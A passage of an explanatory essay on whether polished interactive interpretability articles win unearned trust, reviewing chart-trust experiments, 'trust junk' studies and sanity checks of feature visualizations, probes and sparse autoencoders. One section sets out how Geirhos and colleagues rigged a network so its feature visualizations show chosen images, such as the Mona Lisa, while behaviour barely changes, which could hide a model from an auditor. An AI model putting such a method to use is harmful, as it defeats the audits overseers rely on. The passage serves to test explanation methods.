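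Any estimate of how much time the agents save on an article like Goh's is a guess, because nobody seems to have timed researchers making an interactive article with and without them. Somebody still has to decide what a figure should show, the part of the job that Distill's editors valued most. As with AI-polished prose, once almost anyone can make a custom figure, having one no longer separates careful authors from careless ones.

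### What an outsider still lacks

A feature browser needs data as well as code. For each feature, researchers have to find texts that activate it strongly, weakly and at levels in between. Anthropic's engineers describe doing this for millions of features as a distributed-systems problem, one that requires spreading the work over many machines. They started with a single job and quickly outgrew it. The finished browser looks much the same to a reader however much time or computing power the data took to produce.

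Outsiders also have to train a replacement model if nobody has published a suitable one. Ameisen and colleagues give rough estimates of how long this would take for Google's open Gemma 2 models on a single H100, a chip designed for AI work. For the version with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), training would take about 210 hours, or around nine days. For the version with 9 billion parameters, using more features and more training data, it would take about 3,844 hours, or more than five months. A determined individual could rent enough computing time for the smaller version, but the larger one is closer in scale to a funded project.

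Renting hardware does not give outsiders access to Claude's internals. In a 2026 job advertisement, Anthropic writes that interpretability research "requires deep access to frontier models", meaning the most capable current models. That overstates the requirement for the field as a whole. Ameisen himself told Latent Space that many papers study open models, some small enough to run on a laptop. But a finding about a two-billion-parameter model attracts less attention than one about a product that millions of people use, however well its author presents it.

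Editing time is scarce too. Few independent researchers could ask 35 people to comment on a draft, as Anthropic's team did for *Circuit Tracing*. A language model can correct an outsider's grammar and may catch some errors of reasoning, but it may not be able to replace a colleague who knows which of last year's results failed to hold up.

### Can independents match the style?

The claim that few people could make these pages looks right for 2021. Distill's editors had the template, a large audience and a mentoring scheme, and still couldn't publish articles steadily without exhausting themselves. Some authors outside the large laboratories did succeed. Goh was at the University of California, Davis, when his momentum article appeared in April 2017, but he published in a journal whose editors were known for helping with this sort of work. Ha, the model for self-publication, worked at Google.

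More recent examples are easier to find, but most have an organization behind them. Hanna and Piotrowski had a fellowship and two mentors from the *Circuit Tracing* team. Goodfire, a company, published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* as a web article with the familiar citation boxes. The closest to a solo effort is an undated forum post, *a push towards interactive transformer decoding*, whose author built an interactive viewer and modeled the layout of its network map on Anthropic's figures. The result is a tool rather than a long article with findings.

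It is still hard to find a dated example of a full article in this style published by one person with no institution or fellowship. This is weak evidence that such articles are rare, because a page on a personal website is easy to miss and nobody has tried to count them. People who can make these articles may also stop being independent. Piotrowski was a fellow in May 2025 and is listed as an author on Anthropic's July 2026 paper, and Distill invited some of its authors to become editors.

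By 2026 an independent researcher with a coding agent, an open model and Neuronpedia could probably make a page that a newcomer would struggle to tell from a laboratory's. She would need patience and a good idea for the figures, but she would no longer need a designer. Only Anthropic, however, can build a feature browser for Claude. Readers who take a polished page about a small open model as a sign of a large budget will increasingly be wrong. A page about Claude's internals certainly had a large budget, but most of the money may have gone to the model and computing, and the polish of the figures is a poor guide to how much was spent on checking the claims.

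## Experiments that change how a figure looks and measure trust

Psychologists and visualization researchers have tested how polish affects trust by changing how ordinary charts look and asking people how much they trust them. Most participants were members of the public who saw a chart for a minute or two, and none read an interpretability paper. In some experiments design changed trust a good deal, and in others it made no difference or backfired. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers changed: how attractive a chart was, whether there was a chart at all, or how much data it displayed.

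### Prettier versions of the same data

The best-known result is that people put more trust in graphs they find more beautiful. It comes from *Fooled by beautiful data* (Lin and Thornton, 2021), a preprint that no journal seems to have published. Participants rated how beautiful graphs looked and how much they trusted them. *Beautiful Graphs Increase Trust*, a summary in the newsletter Notes on Persuasion that quotes the preprint at length, says the study used 310 graphs from scientific publications, 110 from news publications and 439 from social media. The result held in all three collections. Graphs in vibrant colours got the highest beauty ratings, and graphs in black, white and red got the lowest.

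On its own, this correlation is weak evidence that beauty causes trust. People who choose colours carefully may also handle data carefully, so the beautiful graphs may have deserved more trust. Participants who liked a graph for some other reason, such as its topic, may also have rated it higher on both questions.

In a fourth study, Lin and Thornton altered graphs to vary how beautiful and how misleading they were. People trusted the same data more when the graph was more beautiful, apparently because they thought better of whoever had made it. Misleading design had no detectable effect on their trust.

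The result for misleading graphs is the more worrying of the two, but it doesn't show that people trust a beautiful graph even after noticing that it misleads. A typical misleading graph has an axis that starts well above zero, so that a small difference looks large, and participants probably didn't notice such tricks. They may also have trusted the misleading graphs slightly less, since a failure to detect an effect doesn't establish that there is none.

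Interpretability figures can mislead by leaving out examples, which is harder to spot than a cut-off axis because even a careful reader can't see what is missing.

### Colour, fonts and cartoon bars

Extra design work can also make people trust a chart less. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2025) took eight infographics from news articles, blogs and other online sources, and made a plain bar chart with the same data and layout for each. Four of the infographics had a cartoon style, with hand-drawn lines and lettering, and four used images of real objects as bars. The researchers asked 148 paid participants, recruited through Prolific, to rate how credible they found each chart's message on a seven-point scale.

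Plain charts averaged 5.04 and decorated charts 4.34, a gap of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average). Most of this gap came from the cartoon charts, which averaged 3.76. Charts with images averaged 4.88, not far below the plain ones.

Participants also had to pick the more credible chart from each pair. Song and colleagues report an odds ratio of about 15 (interval about 6 to 40) in favour of plain charts over cartoon ones, and no significant preference between plain charts and those with images. When they let a quarter of the participants answer "neither", the preference for plain over cartoon charts weakened but didn't disappear. Presumably some of the people who had to choose had seen little difference between the charts.

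In a second experiment, 160 people ranked six versions of a chart from least to most credible, and did this for four topics. Some pairs of charts differed only in colour, font or bar style, which let the researchers measure each effect separately. Colour raised a chart's ranking by about one place on average, even though participants in the first experiment had described grey charts as more scientific. A hand-drawn font lowered the ranking by about 2.75 places, and cartoon bars lowered it by about one.

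The paper is inconsistent about images. In the second experiment, participants ranked image bars below plain bars on most topics. But the abstract lists image bars among the features that enhanced credibility, and the discussion treats them as about as credible as plain bars. The safest conclusion is probably that images make little difference.

An amateurish font reduced trust in a chart much more than colour increased it. This matters when comparing a Distill-style page with an ordinary paper, because an ordinary paper doesn't look amateurish. Song and colleagues suggest that people trust plain charts partly out of habit, because after decades of software defaults they associate standard typefaces and muted colours with scientific detachment. A PDF in a conference template presumably benefits from the same habit, which may partly explain why interactive articles earned so little academic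 credit in 2017.

The right comparison is therefore between two respectable styles. I expect trust to differ less between them than between a cartoon and a bar chart, and either style could be trusted more. People also disagree about what looks credible, and 22 of the 160 participants ranked plain charts last. Scores on a short test of chart reading did not predict how credible people found the charts.

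### Scientists and graphical abstracts

The closest test on scientists concerns graphical abstracts, the overview figures that some journals print to summarize a paper and attract readers. In *Proving the value of visual design in scientific communication*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that graphical abstracts that followed classic design principles made papers seem more interesting, more clearly written and more scientifically rigorous to scientists.

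The higher rating for writing looks like a halo effect, since a better overview figure doesn't change the paper's sentences. It could also be a sensible guess, because an author who can plan a clear figure may well be able to write a clear paragraph. Both explanations also apply to the rating for rigor.

Cheng and colleagues present their finding as good news for designers, while Lin and Thornton present a similar one as a source of bias. Neither study shows whether good design raises trust more than it should.

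This study is more relevant to interpretability than most, because it tested researchers and asked about rigor. But it measured first impressions of a paper from one figure. A specialist who then reads the methods may change her mind, although a bad first impression might stop her from reading them.

### Adding a chart to a paragraph

In 2014, Tal and Wansink made the stronger claim that a chart could persuade people without being attractive or adding information. They gave participants a paragraph about a new drug that cut the share of people who caught a cold from 87% to 47%. Some also saw a two-bar chart of the same numbers. Of those who saw the chart, 28 out of 29 believed the drug reduced illness, compared with 21 of the 31 who saw only the text. Tal and Wansink thought the chart was persuasive because people associate charts with science.

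Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected a less troubling explanation, that the chart may only have made the numbers easier to grasp, since the paragraph spelled them out in words. They repeated the experiment and added a test of understanding. Participants imagined 20 people who would catch a cold without the drug, and estimated how many would still catch one with it. Since 47/87 is about 0.54, the best answer is 11.

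Their first replication followed Tal and Wansink's first experiment. The other three followed the second experiment, in which the drug had a smaller effect (from 83% to 63%) and people who saw no chart read an extra sentence that gave the numbers as numerals. In the table, an error ratio below 1 means people who saw the chart made smaller errors on the comprehension test.

| Replication | Participants | Effect of the chart on belief in the drug | Error ratio, with 95% confidence interval |
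|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, from 32 countries | No increase detected | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 2 | 164, international | No increase detected | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 3 | 176, international | No increase detected | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| 4 | 160, United States | Decrease | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

In the first replication, 87% of people who saw the chart said that the drug really reduced illness, compared with 90% of people who didn't see it. After combining all four replications, Dragicevic and Jansen concluded that the chart probably improved understanding a little and very likely made the text less persuasive.

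Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain why their results differed from the originals. The biggest discrepancy was among people who saw no chart. These participants rated their belief in the drug at 4.7 out of 9 on average in Tal and Wansink's second experiment, and at 6.5 in the replication. The original had only 56 participants, all students, so one unusually sceptical group could have produced much of the effect. Dragicevic and Jansen suggest that the decrease in the fourth replication may have occurred because a bar labelled "Control" reminded people that the numbers came from a clinical trial and called for caution.

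Tal and Wansink had tried to rule out better understanding as an explanation. About half an hour after the main question, they asked participants to recall the percentage by which the drug reduced illness, and found no clear difference between the groups. But this question tested memory rather than understanding, and the experiment was too small to show whether the chart affected even that. Dragicevic and Jansen calculated that the chart could have changed the share of correct answers by anywhere from −17 to +30 percentage points.

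Tal and Wansink also gave some participants a chart whose axis did not start at zero, which made no significant difference to belief. That fits Lin and Thornton's finding that people trusted misleading graphs about as much as honest ones. But Dragicevic and Jansen cite other research in which distorted charts did mislead readers.

Brain images have a similar history. In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported that people rated the scientific reasoning in an article more highly when a brain image accompanied it. In replications published in 2013, Michael and colleagues found that the image had little or no effect. Written cues may have a stronger effect. Dragicevic and Jansen cite experiments in which nonsense mathematics raised the perceived quality of research abstracts and irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying. Perhaps readers treat an equation or a technical sentence as part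 of the argument, and a picture as an illustration of it.

Dragicevic and Jansen mainly conclude that anyone who claims a chart biases readers should first show that it doesn't help them understand the data. They propose measuring persuasion and understanding on a common scale. If a chart increases persuasion much more than understanding, part of the persuasion probably comes from something other than the data.

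Researchers could apply this to interpretability by showing readers either a polished or a plain page about a feature, then asking them which new texts would activate it. If the polished page made readers more confident in the feature's label but no better at these predictions, that would be much stronger evidence of misplaced trust than the rise in confidence alone.

### More detail about the same data

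Interpretability figures are often dense as well as attractive. In *A Four-Stage Framework of Visual Complexity and Trust as Mediated by Effort*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether visual complexity affects trust. They made 24 bar and area charts, starting from a minimal black-and-white design and adding colours, annotations and extra panels, including a world map. All the charts showed the same values, labelled as COVID-19 cases in half of them and as data on penguins in the other half. Each of 759 US participants saw one chart and rated its complexity from 0 to 100. The charts' average ratings ranged from about 12 to 55.

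Lin and colleagues found no significant relationship between complexity and trust in the data. They had not expected this kind of trust to change, because the data stayed the same. The null result is still fairly informative, because the sample was large and participants were asked directly how far they agreed with "I trust this data" and with a statement that they were sceptical of the information.

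Lin and colleagues found that as charts became more complex, what they call trust in the visual design fell slightly, rose, fell again and finally rose at the highest levels of complexity. They describe these changes as four stages, in which added complexity first distracts viewers, then engages them, then overwhelms them and finally makes them disengage. They suggest that in the last stage, viewers may take a chart they cannot follow as a sign of expertise and trust it too much.

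This last suggestion would matter a lot for attribution graphs, but the evidence for it is weak. The curve explains about 2% of the variation in trust, compared with 1.3% for a straight line. The final rise covers complexity ratings from 50 to about 55, at the edge of the data, where curves like this are least reliable.

The measure doesn't fit the explanation either. Participants expressed trust in the design by agreeing that the chart was easy to understand and disagreeing that it was difficult to use. A viewer awed by a chart they couldn't understand should report low trust on both items. If the final rise is real, it means people found the most complex charts slightly easier to follow than the next most complex ones.

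The straight line is a better summary. It implies that trust in the design falls by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale from the simplest chart to the most complex. People found complicated charts somewhat harder to use but still trusted the data.

### Showing more of the data

A figure can also become denser because it contains more information. *Insufficient Information To Assess Trustworthiness* (2026) compared bar charts of averages with sina plots, which draw a dot for every observation and so show how widely the results vary. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan in advance. The 162 participants, again from Prolific, saw the same textbook result in both formats, in random order, and rated each graph's trustworthiness from 0 to 100.

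Participants rated the sina plots as more trustworthy (d = 0.66, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). Most participants (70%) favoured the sina plot, while 17% favoured the bar chart. In comments, participants often criticized the bar charts for giving them too little information to judge.

Seeing both formats may have made the bar chart look worse than it would have alone. When the researchers counted only the first graph each person saw, the effect was d = 0.45. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this means that about 62% of the time, a random person who saw the sina plot first would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the bar chart first. With about 80 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the drop from 0.66 may be due to chance.

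Readers have a good reason to prefer the sina plot. Two averages can differ because nearly everyone in one group scored higher or because of a few extreme cases, and readers need to see the individual points to tell which. Trusting the sina plot more is therefore as reasonable as trusting a label more after it has held up when checked in a feature browser.

But the researchers also report that participants more often trusted the sina plots by default, which suggests that some took the dots as a sign of openness without examining them. An experiment could distinguish these people from those who used the points by including sina plots whose individual points contradict the claim. People who use the points should trust those plots less than the bar charts, while people who merely like to see points should trust them more.

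### What the participants were judging

In these experiments, beauty generally raised trust, and so did showing individual data points, but merely including a chart did not. The drug experiments used an ordinary two-bar chart with spreadsheet defaults, so their failure to replicate is weak evidence about whether an attractive chart would have persuaded people. Lin and Thornton's result also doesn't imply that any chart is better than none.

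The studies also asked different questions. Lin and Thornton asked how much people trusted a graph, Cheng and colleagues asked how rigorous a paper seemed, and Dragicevic and Jansen asked whether a drug worked. People may admire a chart without becoming much more confident that its claim is true, as with the high-contrast text in Vogel and colleagues' experiments. To tell whether the type of design or the type of question matters more, researchers would have to show people plain and beautiful versions of the drug chart and ask whether the drug works.

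There is even less evidence on interactivity, the most distinctive part of the Distill style. Song and colleagues mention an earlier study in which interactive charts in news articles increased engagement but had no significant effect on credibility. That result is a reason to doubt that a slider or hover box by itself makes a claim more believable. But a news chart is much simpler than a feature browser, and readers may use the two differently.

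Nearly all these judgments were also quick. Participants in the complexity experiment looked at their chart for 52 seconds on average, and those in the drug replications were paid 12 to 20 US cents for a whole task that typically took about two minutes. They had no stake in the answer and no reason to look for flaws. A researcher who plans to build on a paper from the Transformer Circuits thread may spend days studying it, read the replies and try the method on another model. If beauty raises trust mainly by making the author seem competent, as Lin and Thornton's results suggest, beauty should also matter less to her because she already has an opinion of Anthropic's team.

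Quick judgments are more relevant to people who see a figure on social media or skim a page before sharing it. These readers resemble the participants in these experiments more closely than specialists do, and they may never read far enough to revise their first impression.

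## Experiments on pictures that explain AI models

Few readers of interpretability research know what a correct picture of the inside of an AI model would look like. Some researchers have tested whether explanations of a model make people trust it when they shouldn't. Others have tested whether pictures help people predict what a network will do, and whether the same method produces equally convincing pictures for a network that has learned nothing.

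### Trust junk

In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues (2024) use *trust junk* to mean a visualization that raises trust in an AI system without any meaningful connection to the model or its data. They adapted the name from "chart junk", decoration that gets in the way of a chart's data. They compare design choices, such as showing a model's accuracy, to knobs. Showing accuracy can help users decide when to rely on the model, but it can also lead them to overlook its errors.

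Wall and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and collected nine common claims about what makes people trust these systems. Two of the claims directly concern the Distill style: that people trust tools that look good, and that they trust tools they can interact with.

The evidence on interactivity comes mostly from studies of people who could change what a system did. In one study, forecasters who could adjust an algorithm's forecasts thought more highly of its performance than those who couldn't. In another, pathologists trusted an image-search algorithm more when they had tools to refine its results. In one case, though, giving a model feedback lowered trust, perhaps because people noticed more of its errors. A reader who moves a slider in an article has no such control over the model, so these results are only loosely relevant to interactive figures.

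The list also can't show how often design makes no difference, because Wall and colleagues drew the claims only from papers that found some effect on trust. They do mention a placebo effect, in which explanations with no information raised trust as much as informative ones did.

### A one-line model with a lot of explanation

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested the idea on a deliberately unfair model. It predicts that law graduates who are Black men will fail the bar exam and that all others will pass. On records of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, the model is right 93.7% of the time, less often than a rule that passes everyone, which would be right 94.8% of the time.

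The final sample was 83 people recruited through Prolific. Each person read eight candidates' profiles, saw the model's prediction for each and judged whether the candidate would pass. The amount of explanation depended on the group:

- 28 people saw only the profile, the prediction and some background, including the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had supposedly built the model.
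- 27 people also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- 28 people saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

All the added information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender, and some of it helped to hide this. For the three similar candidates, Correll and colleagues showed the real exam results instead of the model's predictions. The predictions would have shown every Black man failing.

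People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also agreed with it more often when it was wrong (89.3% of its errors, compared with 75.3%). They averaged 25.3 on a trust scale, compared with 16.8 for people who saw the least. The middle group averaged 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either. People who saw everything were also more satisfied with the explanation.

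The results on fairness are weaker. Participants rated the model on four questions about fairness, and the groups differed significantly only on race. The group with the least information gave the model 3.9 out of 7 for racial fairness, while each of the other groups gave it 4.8. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. No participant worked out the full rule.

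Some of the extra agreement may have had little to do with trust. Nearly everyone in the dataset passed the exam, and the model predicts a pass for nearly everyone. Someone who sees the real results of three similar candidates may learn that most people pass, predict more passes and so agree with the model more often. The higher trust ratings are harder to explain this way.

No group saw a useful explanation, such as a chart showing that only race and gender affected the prediction. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether any additional panel makes people view the model more favorably, or whether they would have rejected the model if a panel had revealed what it relied on. If they would have rejected it, the problem is what the designers chose to leave out, and more disclosure could fix it.

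The experiment also varied the amount of material but not its aesthetic appeal, which Correll and colleagues leave to future work. It is therefore better evidence about long appendices and crowded dashboards than about typography. A paper can be accurate on every page and still reassure readers more than it should if none of its many figures tests the main claim.

### How to compute a feature visualization

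The pictures most closely associated with Distill are *feature visualizations*, images computed to strongly activate a chosen part of a vision network. Chris Olah and colleagues described the best-known version in the journal in 2017, and Distill's later Circuits thread relied on them to suggest what parts of InceptionV1 detect.

The computation usually starts from an image of random noise. A program feeds the image through the network and records how strongly the chosen part responds. It then works out how the response would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the response, and repeats. In symbols, each step replaces the image x with

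x + η ∇[a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the response, ∇ is the gradient (which lists how much each pixel matters), and η sets the step size. R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the response is 3 times the first pixel's value minus the second's, and there is no penalty. The gradient is (3, −1). With η = 0.1, one step brightens the first pixel by 0.3 and darkens the second by 0.1, which raises the response by 1. In a real network the gradient changes as the image does, so the program has to recompute it at every step.

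An image optimized to activate part of a network tends to look like noise without a penalty or similar constraint. Researchers add constraints until the images look more natural, so their design choices become part of the evidence. Unlike a photograph of a dog, which shows something that existed before anyone studied the network, a feature visualization reflects partly what the network responds to and partly what researchers thought a readable image should look like. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, call such images "equal parts art and engineering as they are science".

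### Do the images help people predict a network?

In each trial of an experiment by Borowski and colleagues, a participant saw reference images for one part of InceptionV1, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it very weakly. The participant then chose which of two new photographs would activate that part strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations and close to chance with no reference images. The visualizations therefore contained information about the network. But with ordinary photographs as references, participants were right 92% of the time. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average and were highly confident in a much larger share of their correct answers.

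Photographs might have an unfair advantage in this experiment, because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how networks respond to natural images, so this is the right test. The result also counts against the common argument that feature visualizations show more precisely what a network responds to because they don't have to look natural.

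Accuracy was lower in a second experiment, with 23 people, among those who saw only one strongly activating image for each part, as readers of many publications do. They were right about 65% of the time with a feature visualization and 73% with a photograph. These figures are probably optimistic, because the new photographs came from the extremes, where the right answer should be easiest to see.

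Borowski and colleagues compared hand-picked parts of a network with random ones and found only a small, non-significant difference in participants' accuracy. This gives little support to the suspicion that authors publish images of only the parts that happen to have clear visualizations, though the study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference.

Viewers apparently don't always feel they understand a striking picture. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the images were, the average rating was neutral, and a few people found them exhausting to interpret.

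Defenders of feature visualization could still argue that it shows *why* a part of the network responds. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the face, so they may not reveal which of the two the part responds to. A computed image could show the eye alone. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a part of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different place. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the part more strongly. Someone who knows that the part responds to eyes should pick the copy where the eyes are visible.

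The study had 323 online participants, and each saw either one kind of reference image or none. People with no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the sky. Feature visualizations raised this slightly, to about 68%, but simpler images helped about as much. Ordinary photographs and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot gave 66% to 67%, as did a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations.

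These are fairly direct tests of the Distill style, because they used Distill's method and the network that its Circuits thread studied. They suggest that a feature visualization on its own is weak evidence for a claim about what part of a network detects. They don't discredit the thread's conclusions, since an author can combine the images with other evidence. The feature browsers in Anthropic's later papers also rely on real texts that activate a feature, which are more like the photographs than the visualizations. Results from vision networks may not hold for text, but the comparison favours real examples, the plainer kind of evidence.

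### Does expertise help?

In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues also compared laypeople with people who had experience with feature visualization or at least with this type of network. They expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference. Both groups did better with photographs than with feature visualizations. The only experts in the later study were two of its authors, who knew the task thoroughly, and their accuracy was in the same range as the online participants'.

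Knowing how networks work apparently doesn't help people learn much more from these images, but it may make them less easily fooled. A specialist who can't tell from a picture what a part of a network detects may realize this and ask for other evidence, while a layperson may accept the label in the caption. Neither experiment tested this, because neither used misleading captions.

Other evidence suggests that experts make mistakes too. Correll and colleagues cite earlier work in which even self-described AI experts habitually misread or failed to understand explanation tools. Wall and colleagues describe research in which novices relied too much on a system's wrong advice, while experienced users dismissed its advice, good or bad. If that pattern extends to figures, some specialists may distrust a polished page as indiscriminately as newcomers trust it. Specialists' main advantage may be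 knowing which tests to ask for.

### Making a network show the Mona Lisa

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that someone who can edit a network can choose what its feature visualizations look like while barely changing how the network behaves.

They exploited the fact that images in the middle of a feature visualization look nothing like photographs. Suppose a network has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues added a detector E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a computed image. In simplified form, they then built a new unit A from two intermediate ones:

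B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any response the units can produce. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C equals F, and the new unit responds to feathers. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and B equals D. The program that tries to maximize A therefore maximizes the response to donuts and draws a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced the donut unit with a fixed pattern to make units show arbitrary images, including the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated every visualization in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needed no detector, made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

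A company could use this method to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor who relied on feature visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues think this scenario may rarely be plausible, and there is no reason to suspect anyone at Distill of it. Their demonstration still shows that a picture can be completely disconnected from how the network processes photographs, with nothing in the picture to reveal this.

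Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a milder version of the problem in ordinary networks. If a computed image of a cat shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. They found that the computed images activated largely different units. They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

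That conclusion seems a little too strong. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, people predicted responses to photographs with 82% accuracy from these images alone, which would be impossible if the images were unrelated to natural inputs. The network may process a computed image along an unusual path, but the image can still share something with the photographs that activate the same unit. Geirhos and colleagues call the images useful. They also prove that nobody can guarantee the method's reliability without already knowing a lot about the network, so researchers need some other way to check each claim.

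### What an untrained network can show

One way to check an explanation method is to run it on an untrained network, which has learned nothing because its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) are still random. If the method produces plausible explanations for this network, then plausible explanations of a trained network are not evidence that the trained network learned anything.

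Suppose a method gives plausible results for 90% of the parts of a trained network and 85% of the parts of an untrained one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a given part had learned something should raise that to about 51% after seeing a plausible picture, however beautiful it is.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made this test well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision about an image. They replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage. In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorize wrong answers.

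Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers of the network were random. The maps from two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should.

Other methods gave visually misleading results. One of them multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. After randomization, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph, although the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the decision. The reason is easy to see with a handwritten digit on a black background. Every background pixel has a value of 0, so the product there is 0 for any weights, and the outline of the digit remains visible.

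Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a neural network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A map that outlines a bird looks right because people expect the bird to matter, and Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging these methods by eye.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) presents evidence that the test's results depend on the data. If a photograph contains only one object, maps for trained and untrained networks may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, Guided Backpropagation passed the test along with plain gradients. A failure may therefore reflect the chosen images as much as the method, and researchers need tasks where a trained network should behave clearly differently from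 an untrained one.

### A worked case: does BERT know a good review?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, regions of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and some appeared active by chance.

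The paper argues that similar false discoveries occur in interpretability, and tests a common kind of claim about BERT, an older language model. Researchers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict a property of a text from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, they may conclude that the network represents that property. In this test, the property was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

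Researchers trained a probe on each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences. At every layer, the probe did much better than random guessing. A chart of these results would look like good evidence that BERT represents sentiment throughout.

They then replaced BERT's weights with random ones 100 times and trained new probes on each random copy. To compare the real network with the copies, they calculated

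p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four copies match or beat the real network, p is 5/101, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and a fifth raises it to 6/101, just over. BERT therefore has to outscore at least 96 of the 100 copies, which it didn't do at any layer.

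Probes do well on copies of a network with random weights because those copies still receive the words. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" produce different activity even in these copies, and a probe can learn which pattern goes with which kind of review. The probe's success reflects information in the text, which the network may only have passed along.

The probe's accuracy looked like strong evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment when compared with random guessing, but it is weak evidence when compared with an untrained network. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies tended to grow in the later layers, and a better test might detect it.

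Some claims survive comparison with models that have random weights. When the authors probed BERT for parts of speech, its middle layers beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline. They also repeated a well-known test of whether a language model represents where places are on a map. Much of this information was already present in the model's representations of individual words, before later layers processed them. But the trained model's last layers clearly outperformed versions in which the layers after those word representations had random weights, so the original claim held up in a more modest form.

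### Features in networks that have learned nothing

The version of this test most relevant to the Transformer Circuits thread concerns *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. *Towards Monosemanticity* used one to extract its features.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of various sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored the features automatically. A language model read texts that activated a feature and described the feature, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated it. A description that fits well gets a high score.

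In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The scores dropped to about chance when the researchers fed a model meaningless noise instead of consistent representations of words. The scoring therefore responded to some property that could exist without any learning.

The problem was worse in larger models. Among the smallest models, trained ones scored noticeably higher than random ones. This agrees with *Towards Monosemanticity*, which compared trained and random one-layer transformers and found a clear difference in scores. Anthropic's researchers deserve credit for running that control, but its result may not hold for the much larger models in their later papers.

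*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) restricted the autoencoder rather than changing the language model. In different versions, some of the autoencoder's parts were fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well on several other standard tests.

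One of the restrictions was rather loose, since it let each feature's direction move until its cosine similarity with the random starting point fell to 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). At that limit, 36% of the direction's squared length comes from training, so calling the result random would be misleading. The small gap in scores still shows that how much freedom an autoencoder had to learn barely affects its scores on these tests.

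Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with 3,200 known features, so they could check an autoencoder's results against the true features, which are unknown in real language models. In the more realistic version, three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which a reader might take as a sign of success.

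A reader could sometimes see a difference that these scores miss. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models mostly responded to one or a few words or word fragments in every layer. Features from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. A feature browser can reveal that a feature called "religion" responds only to the word "God", which a table of average scores would not show.

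## What readers say they infer from design

In *Visualization Vibes*, Morgenstern, Fox and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at length about what they inferred from the design of charts, which a rating on a seven-point scale can't show even when it shows that a design changed someone's opinion. The interviewees pictured the people who had made the charts, and their opinion of those people affected whether they trusted the chart.

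### Guessing who made a chart

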